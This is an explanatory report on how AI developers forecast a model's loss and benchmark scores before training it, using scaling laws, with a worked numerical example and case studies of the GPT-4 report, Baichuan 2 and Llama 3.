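# How well AI developers predict their own models' capabilities before training

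## What a forecast before training is and how one is made

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Training one at the largest scale costs so much that a developer rarely gets to do it twice. Developers therefore train much smaller models first, look at how performance improves with scale, and extrapolate to the large model before committing the money. Researchers call the formula behind such a forecast a scaling law. Most published scaling laws concern the model's average error in predicting text, but people usually want to know what the model will be able to do, which is harder to forecast.

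### The quantities involved

Training begins with pre-training, the main phase. The developer feeds the model a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or fragments of words). At each position, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. An optimization algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

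Loss is the average error of these predictions on held-out text, which the developer kept out of the training data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) calculated it by taking the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, reversing the sign, and averaging over all tokens. Lower is better, and a loss of 0 would mean that the model gave every correct token a probability of 100 percent. At a loss of 2, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14 percent, and at 1.25, about 29 percent. Loss depends on how the developer splits text into tokens, so the losses of two unrelated models are not directly comparable.

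Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at roughly six operations per parameter per training token, or C ≈ 6ND for a model with N parameters and D tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by this formula.

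Loss means little to anyone outside the field, so developers also report benchmark scores, which measure how well a model does on a set of test tasks (for example, the share of programming problems it solves). Developers then turn the pre-trained model into a product customers can use through later phases of training, called post-training. These include reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to a score for its answers. Because post-training changes the model, a forecast for the pre-trained model may not hold for the product.

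### Why developers forecast

Hoffmann and colleagues gave the basic reason for forecasting: a developer often knows in advance how much compute it will have, and can typically train a model of that size only once. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the same argument from the engineering side, that extensive tuning is not feasible for a run as large as GPT-4's. Small runs use so little compute that a developer can make hundreds of mistakes with them. If a developer increases data in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that one run of a model with 1 billion parameters then uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million parameters, or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

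The accuracy of these forecasts also bears on whether AI training is more like engineering or blind search, which means trying variations without knowing which will work and keeping those that do, as biological evolution does. An engineer can calculate what load a bridge will carry before anyone builds it. Training shares something important with bridge-building if developers can tell beforehand what a training run will produce, but looks more like blind search if they find out only afterwards. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) thought that scaling laws move development away from "artisanal trial-and-error" and towards predictable engineering, but they made that claim for overall performance and held that specific abilities remain unpredictable.

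### The procedure

The developer starts by fixing a recipe: the architecture, the data and the optimizer settings. Some settings have to change with scale, so the recipe is a rule that turns a compute budget into a full configuration. For example, Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the documentation for one model in an open series from 2026, includes a correction factor that roughly halves the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) when the amount of training text grows tenfold. The aim is for the small models and the large one to lie on a single curve. If the developer changes the data between the small runs and the large one, the forecast describes a large model trained on the old data, which is not the model the developer will train.

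The next step is to train the small models. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected data on 485 published models, fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them, and concluded that five models are a safe number to fit on. Adding more models helps, even small ones, because two runs that differ only in their random starting values can end up to 3.5 percent apart in loss, and one unlucky run can distort the whole curve. Poor settings can also spoil the fit. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256.

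The developer then fits a formula to the losses of the small runs. A common choice is

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute and L(C) is the loss the model reaches. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies that term by the same factor, 10^b. The constant a sets how large the term is to begin with. The constant c is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes.

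The loss includes a constant part, c, because text is to some degree unpredictable, so even a perfect model could not bring its loss to zero, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) explains. For example, no model can predict with certainty which name a novelist will pick for a new character. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves without a constant, though they noted that the trend must flatten before it reaches zero. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) used the form with a constant for images, video and mathematics, but could not get a meaningful estimate of it for language, even with data from the largest models of the time. This difficulty recurs because researchers cannot observe c directly and can only estimate it from the slight bend in a curve that is still far above it.

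Hoffmann and colleagues used a fuller version that treats model size and data separately:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for finite model size, and the third is the penalty for finite training data. If the developer splits its compute optimally between N and D, the two penalties shrink in proportion, and the formula reduces to the simpler one with b = −αβ/(α + β) and c = E. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a new fit to the Chinchilla data with α ≈ 0.35, β ≈ 0.37 and E ≈ 1.82, which gives b ≈ −0.18 and c ≈ 1.82.

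To fit the curve, a computer searches for the constants that bring it closest to the measured losses. The developer then extrapolates by putting the large run's compute into the formula and calculating the loss. Before extrapolating, a careful developer tests the curve by fitting it to all but the largest of the small runs and checking whether it predicts the loss of the run left out. The forecast itself can be compared with the actual loss only after the large model has finished training.

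Choshen and colleagues estimate that an error of about 4 percent of the loss is typically the best a forecast can achieve, because loss varies between training runs. They also tested a simple baseline, which assumes that the large model will do no better than the best small one. Its error averaged 18 percent, so a scaling law with an error of 15 percent would be only slightly better than assuming no improvement.

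### A worked example

To use invented numbers, suppose the large run, the target, uses 1 unit of compute and the true curve has a = 0.25, b = −0.1 and c = 1. The developer trains three small models with a millionth, a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the target's compute, and measures losses of about 2.00, 1.79 and 1.63.

The first tenfold step in compute lowered the loss by 0.205 and the next by 0.163, which is smaller by a factor of 1.26. If the drops keep shrinking by that factor, the four remaining steps up to the target will lower the loss by 0.129, 0.103, 0.081 and 0.065. Together they take the loss from 1.63 to 1.25, which matches the formula (0.25 × 1 + 1 = 1.25).

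Suppose the developer leaves out c and fits L(C) = aC^b, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The best fit has an exponent of about −0.044 and appears to match the three small runs very well.

| Compute (target = 1) | True loss | Fit without c | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 (used in the fit) | 2.00 | 1.99 | −0.2% |
| 10^-5 (used in the fit) | 1.79 | 1.80 | +0.4% |
| 10^-4 (used in the fit) | 1.63 | 1.62 | −0.2% |
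| 10^-3 | 1.50 | 1.47 | −2.1% |
| 10^-2 | 1.40 | 1.33 | −5.1% |
| 10^-1 | 1.31 | 1.20 | −8.9% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.08 | −13.5% |

An error of less than half a percent, well below the noise between real runs, grows to 13.5 percent at the target. At about six times the target's compute, the line falls below 1, which is impossible in this example. The same problem occurs with real data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, leaving out the constant for six models from the openly published Pythia series changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two. According to the notes to *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an interactive page of fits to small runs, the version without a floor predicts too low a loss at very large compute.

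The problem remains even with the right formula, because c has to be estimated from the small runs. Suppose the developer keeps c but rounds the three losses to 2.00, 1.79 and 1.63 before fitting. No loss changes by more than 0.005, but the estimate of c rises from 1.00 to about 1.12, and the forecast rises from 1.25 to about 1.29. Lourie and colleagues saw this on a larger scale when they fitted the same law to independent samples of 128 runs each. The curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) includes a simulation in which the uncertainty band around a forecast widens steadily with distance from the small runs, even though the irreducible loss is treated as known.

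A small error in forecast loss can also correspond to a large difference in compute. In the invented example, a forecast that is 1 percent too high (1.2625 instead of 1.25) matches the loss that a run with about 40 percent less compute would reach.

### Four questions to ask of a forecast

The claim that a developer predicted its model's performance means little unless the measure is specified. Loss is the easiest to predict, because it averages over a huge number of tokens and changes smoothly. A benchmark score is harder, and the performance of the finished product after post-training is harder still. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) says that scaling laws generally predict only the pre-training loss, and that a developer who pays for a larger model is "buying a mystery box" as far as specific skills go.

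The extrapolation factor measures how far a forecast reaches. It is the compute of the predicted run divided by that of the largest run used to make the forecast. In the worked example it is 10,000. For GPT-4, OpenAI reported factors of at least 10,000 for loss and 1,000 for a set of programming problems. It matters whether a factor refers to compute or parameters, because if data grow in proportion to model size, a 10,000-fold increase in compute is only a 100-fold increase in parameters.

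A registered forecast is one written down before the outcome is known. For example, the Marin team committed itself to a loss of 2.252 before it launched the run described in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026). A retrospective fit is computed after the outcome is known, with the large run held out of the fit. Choshen and colleagues worked this way, and it is the only practical way to study hundreds of models at once. But it is weaker evidence, even when the researcher is honest, because the researcher can choose among so many defensible methods. For two families of models, Choshen and colleagues found that discarding the first 10 billion tokens of each training run cut the error from over 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent. Later forecasters can use this finding, but someone forecasting those models beforehand might not have known to discard those tokens.

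The date of a forecast also matters, because forecasting is much easier with partial results from the large run than with small runs alone. Choshen and colleagues could generally estimate a model's final loss from about a third of the way through its training.

A company that forecasts twenty benchmark scores and publishes only the five that came out well will look accurate even if its method is poor. Registering the forecasts internally does not solve this, because outsiders see only what the company later chooses to show them. Publishing the full list of forecasts before the training run ends does. Without that list, readers can tell that some forecasts succeeded but cannot work out how often the method fails.

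## The forecasts in the GPT-4 report

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report that includes a short section on "predictable scaling". The section contains two forecasts. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from runs with a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its ability to write short Python programs from runs with a thousandth. The second forecast covered only part of one benchmark. People often merge the two and wrongly say that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's abilities from runs with a ten-thousandth of its compute.

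| | Loss | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Final loss on OpenAI's internal code | Mean log pass rate on groups of HumanEval problems |
| Extrapolation factor | At least 10,000 | At least 1,000 |
| Formula | L(C) = aC^b + c | −E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k) |
| Date of the forecast | Shortly after the run started | Before training ended |
| Information used | No partial results from the run | Only what OpenAI knew before training |
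| Outcome, according to OpenAI | "High accuracy" | Very accurate on one group, nearly as good on most others, too optimistic on the easiest |

### The loss forecast

OpenAI followed the procedure described above. It trained small models by the same method as GPT-4 and fitted the formula that includes an irreducible loss. The compute axis of its chart starts at a ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute. If the small runs start there too, they span about six factors of ten, and the forecast extends another four. That is a much better basis for estimating c than the three runs in the worked example, which spanned two factors of ten.

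The held-out text was a large dataset of code from OpenAI's internal codebase. This was a sensible choice, because unpublished code is unlikely to end up in training data collected from the internet. OpenAI says it chose to predict loss because loss tends to be less noisy than other measures. But the forecast is for code, and OpenAI published no equivalent for ordinary prose.

OpenAI says that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" but gives no percentage error, so readers have to judge from the chart. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* (2023), by an outside forecaster, puts GPT-4's loss at about 1.2 bits per word, based on reading the chart. The vertical axis is marked from 1 to 6 bits. An error of 1 percent would be 0.012 bits, or about a quarter of a percent of that range, which is too small to see. An error of 13.5 percent, like the one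 from leaving out the constant in the worked example, would be about 0.16 bits and probably visible. Readers can therefore rule out a very large error, but they can't tell an excellent forecast from a decent one.

The forecast also served as a test of OpenAI's training software. If GPT-4's loss had come out well above the curve, engineers would have had reason to look for a bug. In its announcement of the model, OpenAI says it rebuilt that software over two years and trained GPT-3.5 as a first "test run", which led it to find and fix some bugs. It calls GPT-4 its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict. So OpenAI's ability to predict performance came partly from this engineering work.

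### The HumanEval forecast

HumanEval is a benchmark of programming problems, each of which asks for a short Python function. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so researchers can pose the same problem many times and record the pass rate, the share of attempts that produce a working function. OpenAI found that pass rates approximately followed this formula:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

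The left-hand side has the same form as loss, but it uses the probability of solving a whole problem instead of the probability of the correct token, and it averages over problems. The constants α and k are positive, so the value falls steadily as compute grows.

The logarithm makes the trend much easier to extend. With invented constants of α = 0.5 and k = 0.15, and the large model's compute set to 1, the formula gives 3.97 at a millionth of that compute, 1.41 at a thousandth, and 0.5 at the full amount. These values correspond to pass rates of about 2 percent, 24 percent and 61 percent. The pass rates rise unevenly, but the logged values form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

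OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets by difficulty, which it judged by how well smaller models did. It made a forecast for each bucket. The chart in the report shows the third easiest bucket, which holds 23 problems. If the other buckets are about the same size, the chart covers roughly one in seven of the benchmark's problems.

OpenAI registered these forecasts before training ended and says it used only information from before training began. A dated record can show when OpenAI wrote down a forecast, but outsiders have to take its word that nobody adjusted the forecast after seeing how the run was going.

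#### Problems the method has to leave out

The method fails when a model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is infinitely negative. Very low pass rates are also hard to measure, since a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts needs about that many to produce one success. OpenAI therefore limited the fit to a set of models and problems in which every model solved every problem at least once, given "some large sample budget".

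The forecast estimates how much more often a large model will solve problems that small models already solve occasionally. It cannot estimate when a model will first solve a problem on which all the smaller models fail, which for many people is the more important question, particularly where the ability is dangerous.

The restriction can also distort the fit. Suppose a small model has a true pass rate of 0.5 percent on every problem in a group, and researchers allow it 100 attempts at each. It will solve about 39 percent of the problems at least once, and its measured pass rate on those will be at least 1 percent, twice the true rate. If the researchers drop the other problems, they overestimate the small model's performance, so the fitted curve rises too slowly and the forecast for the large model is too low. More attempts reduce this bias, but OpenAI does not say how many it used.

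#### Why this is not the headline score

The score that companies advertise for HumanEval is the plain percentage of problems solved. OpenAI reports 67.0 percent for GPT-4 and 48.1 percent for GPT-3.5, and it published no forecast of GPT-4's figure. The forecast concerned the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is equivalent to a geometric mean (for two problems, the square root of the product of their pass rates). The headline score behaves like an ordinary arithmetic mean. These can be far apart, as three imaginary models tested on the same two problems show:

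| Pass rate on the easier problem | Pass rate on the harder problem | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.505 |

A forecast of 0.10 for the geometric mean would be exactly right for all three models, even though one has an arithmetic mean five times that of another. The two measures also respond differently to improvements. Doubling the middle model's pass rate on the harder problem, from 0.02 to 0.04, raises its geometric mean as much as doubling its pass rate on the easier problem, from 0.5 to 1. The arithmetic mean rises by 1 percentage point in the first case and 25 in the second.

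Sorting problems by difficulty reduces this gap, since problems in the same bucket should have similar pass rates. But deriving the 67.0 percent figure from OpenAI's forecasts would still require knowing how pass rates vary within each bucket and guessing how GPT-4 would do on the 15 problems OpenAI left out.

### Where the forecasts missed

OpenAI describes its forecast for the third easiest bucket as very accurate and says its forecasts for the other five were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI does not say by how much or why.

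It is odd that the forecasts were least accurate on the easiest problems. One possible explanation is that the formula has no constant term, which implies that with enough compute a model will solve every problem on every attempt. Suppose a bucket has 20 problems, and one is so confusingly worded that no model solves it on more than 37 percent of attempts. The value for the bucket then cannot fall below 0.05, however large the model. A floor of 0.05 makes little difference on hard problems, where the values are well above 1, but on the easiest problems the forecast may be 0.02, less than half the floor. OpenAI also notes that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale, which would have a similar effect. This explanation is a guess, but omitting the constant term would be the same kind of error as leaving out the irreducible loss.

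OpenAI gives another example of an ability that is hard to predict. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a competition to find tasks on which models get worse as their compute increases. In one winning task, Hindsight Neglect, models must say whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. In the difficult cases, a good bet loses or a bad one wins, so a model that judges by the outcome gets the answer wrong. OpenAI plotted the accuracy of three of its smaller models (ada, babbage and curie), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Accuracy declined with scale among the smaller models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

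Hindsight Neglect is limited evidence against OpenAI's method, because OpenAI published no numerical forecast for the task that could have failed. The five models also came from different product generations and were not all trained the same way, so new data or post-training may have contributed to the improvement along with scale. The example does show that a consistent trend across several models can be a poor guide to the next one, and that people looking only at the smaller models had no obvious way to know the trend would not continue.

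### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, and training compute, data and method, citing competition and safety. In Fortune (2023), Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic AI, complained that the 98-page paper disclosed "nothing" about the training set. The missing compute figure is a greater obstacle to checking the forecasts. Both charts give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and OpenAI did not publish the fitted constants. With the constants and the compute, an outsider could have calculated what the same curves implied for a run ten times larger and compared that with OpenAI's later models.

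OpenAI also does not give a full list of its forecasts, so their number and success rate are unknown. The company says that it could predict "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance. It shows one loss curve and one bucket out of six, covers the remaining buckets in a sentence, and does not say whether it tried to forecast anything else. Selective reporting is less of a concern because OpenAI volunteered the miss on the easiest bucket. It also wrote in the announcement that it was only starting to develop ways of predicting measures easier to interpret than loss, which suggests that there were not many other capability forecasts to leave out.

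The results that attracted most attention came with no published forecast at all. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which put it around the top tenth of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored 213 and was around the bottom tenth. Other exams improved much less, or not at all:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| AP Calculus BC (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
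| AP English Literature (1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |

OpenAI could not have predicted from a forecast of loss on computer code that the model would improve sharply in law and calculus but not in literary essays. When OpenAI tested the pre-trained model and the finished one on the exams' multiple-choice questions, they did equally well on average, so the ability mostly came from pre-training, the phase that scaling laws describe. Post-training therefore does little to excuse the lack of forecasts for exam results.

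### An outsider's forecast of GPT-4's score

One person outside OpenAI did publish a forecast of a headline score. In February 2023, about a month before GPT-4's release, the forecaster behind the *Retrospective* predicted its result on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4 had finished training by then, but OpenAI had not released its results, so for the public this was a registered forecast.

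The forecaster guessed GPT-4's training compute at 5.63 × 10^24 FLOP and used published scaling laws to estimate a loss of 1.87. A straight line fitted to the losses and MMLU scores of earlier models then gave a predicted score of 79.4 percent, compared with GPT-4's actual score of 86.4 percent.

The forecast looks better or worse depending on how the error is measured. The forecaster put the error at 8.1 percent, which is the 7-point miss divided by the actual score. But scores cannot go above 100, and the forecast implied that GPT-4 would get 20.6 percent of the questions wrong when it got 13.6 percent wrong, so it predicted about 50 percent too many mistakes. A guess that GPT-4 would match the record at the time, 75.2 percent, would have been 11.2 points too low. The forecast based on scaling laws reduced that error by a little over a third.

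Some of the remaining error came from the forecaster's guess about compute. The research organization Epoch AI later estimated GPT-4's training compute at about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly four times the forecaster's figure. The forecaster also assumed that GPT-4 would contain no significant algorithmic advances. OpenAI knew the true compute figure and would not have had to make the assumption about algorithms, so the outsider's error is a poor measure of how well OpenAI could have forecast the same score.

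The step from loss to benchmark score is more worrying because insiders have to take it too. When the forecaster worked backwards from GPT-4's actual score, the implied loss was about 1.85. The difference between 1.87 and 1.85 is about 1 percent and corresponds to 7 points on MMLU. If the relationship between loss and MMLU is really this steep, even a loss forecast that achieves Choshen and colleagues' 4 percent error could leave the benchmark score very uncertain.

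The forecaster also tried to check the predicted loss against OpenAI's chart, but outsiders had little information to work with. The retrospective converts 1.2 bits per word into 1.73 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), but a bit is about 0.69 nats, so the correct figure is 0.83. Even the correct figure could not have tested the prediction, because OpenAI had measured loss on its own code and the forecaster had predicted it for general text.

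### The plan to register forecasts

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins". This would have improved on the GPT-4 forecasts by covering more than programming and by registering the predictions before the run. OpenAI did not say it would publish them. It may have registered some privately, but neither its system card for GPT-4.5 nor its announcement of GPT-6 Astra contains any such predictions.

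OpenAI continued to describe forecasting as part of its safety work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, assigned "forecasting of risks" to a dedicated team, along with research, evaluations and monitoring. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes the document's promise to move the discussion towards "concrete measurements and data-driven predictions". In a February 2025 progress report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) again listed forecasting frontier capabilities among the team's main tasks. These documents show that OpenAI gave people the job of forecasting, but not what those people predicted or how often they were right.

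GPT-4.5, which came out later that month, was a good opportunity to carry out the plan. It was OpenAI's largest language model at the time and, like GPT-4, mainly an attempt to scale up pre-training. Its system card, which describes the model's testing and risks, reports evaluations during training, on early post-trained versions and on the finished model, but no scores predicted before training (OpenAI, 2025). Public statements by OpenAI staff about the model are a different kind of evidence from a registered forecast. OpenAI writes that it is "still exploring its capabilities" and is eager to see uses it might not have expected.

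In that card, GPT-4.5 did better than its predecessor GPT-4o on many tasks, but on most of the evaluations for dangerous capabilities it scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. These results would have been a good test of a forecast from small runs. Without one, readers cannot tell whether they were roughly what OpenAI expected before it trained the larger model.

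The plan also became harder to apply as OpenAI's methods changed. When OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it explained that advances in reasoning allowed it to improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". OpenAI's promise to register predictions before large runs does not cover improvements made between them.

This cannot explain the lack of forecasts in OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, because the company said that Astra came from its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 processors (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model's scores on dozens of benchmarks with those of earlier and rival models, but not with forecasts. The improvements over OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, vary widely. The score rose from 59.9 to 60.3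 percent on LifeSciBench, a science benchmark, and from 5.5 to 39.0 percent on a set of tasks that involve turning recently discovered software vulnerabilities into working attacks. It would be very useful to know whether OpenAI expected the second increase before training, but the announcement doesn't include this information.

The overview and training sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contain no registered forecast either, but the card describes one judgement that OpenAI made in advance. After a security incident involving the company Hugging Face, OpenAI "determined that Astra might reach the Critical level" of cyber capability and strengthened its safeguards. Astra later met that threshold. The warning was useful because it led OpenAI to pause work that did not comply with the new safeguards. But it concerned a model already under development, so it was not a prediction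 made from small runs before training.

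## Forecasts in later model reports

Several other developers have published forecasts for their own models since GPT-4. Most of these are forecasts of loss, and they extrapolate much less far than OpenAI's. The most ambitious is Meta's forecast of the percentage of questions Llama 3 405B would answer correctly on a benchmark.

### Forecasts of loss over short distances

Six months after GPT-4's release, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) described a similar exercise at the Chinese company Baichuan in *Baichuan 2*. They trained models of 10 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 1 trillion tokens and fitted the formula with an irreducible loss. They used the curve to predict the final losses of two larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. They say the curve predicted these losses "with high accuracy" and plot the results on a chart, but they give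 no percentage error.

If the 3-billion-parameter model saw the full trillion tokens, the extrapolation factors are only about 6 and 11. In the worked example, the last tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss from 1.31 to 1.25, so a forecaster who assumed no improvement would be wrong by 5 percent. For a forecast over such a short distance to be impressive, its error has to be much smaller than that.

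The two large models represent the order of tokens differently, so their recipes are not identical, but Baichuan treated them as points on a single curve. Its preliminary experiments had found that the choice made no significant difference to performance. This suggests that a forecast can hold despite some changes to the recipe, provided the developer has checked that they don't harm performance.

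*MAP-Neo* (2024), which describes an open bilingual model, extrapolated somewhat further. It used three models of 250 to 980 million parameters to predict the loss of one with 7.8 billion, a factor of about 24 in compute. The large model's loss was 0.6591, which the paper describes as close to the prediction. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a model with 1 billion parameters for European languages, likewise calls its predicted and actual loss curves consistent, but adds that training more small models would improve the fit.

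### Meta's forecast of a benchmark score

Meta released Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. Meta trained it with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 50 times the compute used for its largest Llama 2 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast the model's score on a benchmark.

Meta first predicted how much probability the large model would assign to the correct answers on a benchmark, then converted that probability into a predicted score. The published example is ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams.

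Meta measured probability as the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer. This is calculated in the same way as loss, but only over the text of the correct answer, so lower is again better. Meta fitted a straight line relating this quantity to training compute, using only small models trained on the Llama 3 data mix with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP.

Meta converted the result into a score by fitting a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. A model that assigns very little probability to correct answers scores about as well as chance, or 25 percent with four options. As that probability rises, the score climbs steeply and then levels off near 100 percent.

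Meta fitted the sigmoid to the small models and the Llama 2 family, which it had trained earlier on different data and with a different tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). It presumably added the Llama 2 models because the small ones scored too low to show where the curve levels off. Fitting one curve to both families is reasonable only if a given log-likelihood corresponds to the same score in both.

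Meta calls the resulting forecast "quite accurate" and says it only slightly underestimated the final performance of the 405B model. Meta charts the forecast and the outcome but does not state the error. The underestimate is mildly surprising because a straight line has no floor. Like the fit without c in the worked example, it should eventually predict too low a negative log-likelihood and therefore too high a score. Some other error evidently mattered more over this extrapolation.

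### How demanding the ARC Challenge test was

Dividing 3.8 × 10^25 by 10^22 gives an extrapolation factor of 3,800. Meta describes the forecast as extrapolating "over four orders of magnitude", which is a slight overstatement because four orders of magnitude would be a factor of 10,000.

The figure of 3,800 applies only to the straight line. To fit the sigmoid, Meta also used Llama 2 models, the largest of which had about a fiftieth of the target's compute. Meta therefore predicted the probability of correct answers from very small runs, but relied on data from much larger models to convert that probability into a score. A developer without an earlier family of large models could not have made the forecast in the same way.

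The target was also in an easy part of the curve. Suppose the score follows this invented sigmoid, where x is the negative log-likelihood:

score = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10(x − 0.8)))

If the forecaster predicts x = 0.80 and the true value is 0.75, the forecast score is 62.5 percent and the true score is 71.7 percent, an error of about 9 points. If the forecaster predicts 0.40 and the true value is 0.35, the scores are 98.7 and 99.2 percent. The same 0.05 error in the probability changes the score by only half a point here, because the curve is nearly flat in this range.

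Llama 3 405B was close to the flat part of the curve. After post-training it scored 96.9 percent on ARC Challenge, while GPT-4 scored 96.4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.7. The forecast was for the pre-trained model, whose score may have been different, but the best models of the time were so close together that guessing it would score about the same as GPT-4 would have worked well.

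Other benchmarks in Meta's results would have been more demanding tests:

| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 83.4 | 94.8 | 96.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 48.3 | 66.4 | 73.3 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 51.9 | 68.0 | 73.8 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 32.8 | 46.7 | 51.1 |
| Nexus, use of software tools | 38.5 | 56.7 | 58.7 |

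On GPQA, for example, the large model still got about half the questions wrong, so a forecast could have been far too high or far too low. Meta writes that it used the method to forecast performance on benchmark "data sets", but it shows the result only for ARC Challenge. It may have chosen that benchmark because it illustrates the method clearly, or because the forecast was accurate.

Meta also gives no date for the forecast and does not mention writing it down before pre-training, so it may be a retrospective fit. Meta says that the analysis makes it possible to predict the score before pre-training begins, which is true of the method, since none of the inputs come from the large run.

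### The forecast that set the model's size

Meta also used its small runs to decide how large to make Llama 3. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more text, and the lowest loss comes from a combination somewhere in between.

To find it, Meta trained models of several sizes at each compute budget, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters overall. At each budget it plotted the losses and fitted a parabola through them, whose lowest point marks the best combination. It then fitted a formula to these lowest points:

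D(C) = AC^α

Meta estimated how the best number of training tokens changes with compute. Extrapolating to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP gave a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta trained one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

When extrapolating this far, a difference of less than 0.01 in the exponent changes the recommended model size by about 200 billion parameters. Meta reports α = 0.53 and A = 0.29. These constants give about 10.5 trillion tokens, which would leave enough compute for a model of about 600 billion parameters. An exponent of about 0.538 reproduces Meta's figure of 16.55 trillion tokens, so Meta presumably calculated with more digits than it printed.

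The parabolas became flatter as compute increased, so moderately larger or smaller models would have reached almost the same loss. Meta says this is why it was comfortable rounding to 405 billion parameters.

This forecast influenced Llama 3 far more than the one for ARC Challenge did. Nobody knows whether it was right, because checking it would require several more runs at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with models of different sizes. The curves are flat enough to suggest that a modest error would have mattered little, though their flatness at the target budget is extrapolated from runs with less than a thousandth of that compute.

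Meta similarly used small runs to choose its training data. It trained several small models on each candidate mix and used the results to predict how a large model would perform on that mix. Before settling on a final mix, it checked the extrapolation by training a larger model on the best candidate and testing that model on important benchmarks. About half of the final mix was general knowledge, and about a quarter was mathematics and reasoning.

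### Small-scale results that did not carry over

One of Meta's experiments shows why such checks are useful. Near the end of pre-training, developers often lower the learning rate gradually to zero while feeding the model especially good data, a phase called annealing. Meta tested the effect of adding the training problems from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH, during this phase.

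The 8B model's performance on held-out problems improved by 24.0 percent on GSM8K and 6.4 percent on MATH, but the 405B model's improvements were negligible. A developer who had tested only the 8B model would have wrongly expected a substantial improvement in the 405B model.

Meta's explanation is that the large model could already reason well enough without practice on that type of problem. Another possibility is that the large model had little room to improve. This may partly explain the result on GSM8K, where the finished 405B model scored 96.8 percent, but it is less convincing for MATH, where the model scored 73.8 percent.

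The mistake would not have affected Llama 3, because Meta kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of its annealing data to keep the benchmarks fair. But Meta used a closely related experiment to judge the quality of small datasets. It annealed a half-trained 8B model on 40 billion tokens, 30 percent of them from the new dataset, and measured the effect. Meta chose this method because it was more efficient than doing scaling-law runs for every dataset. The GSM8K result suggests that some datasets that looked valuable in this test may have done little for the 405B model.

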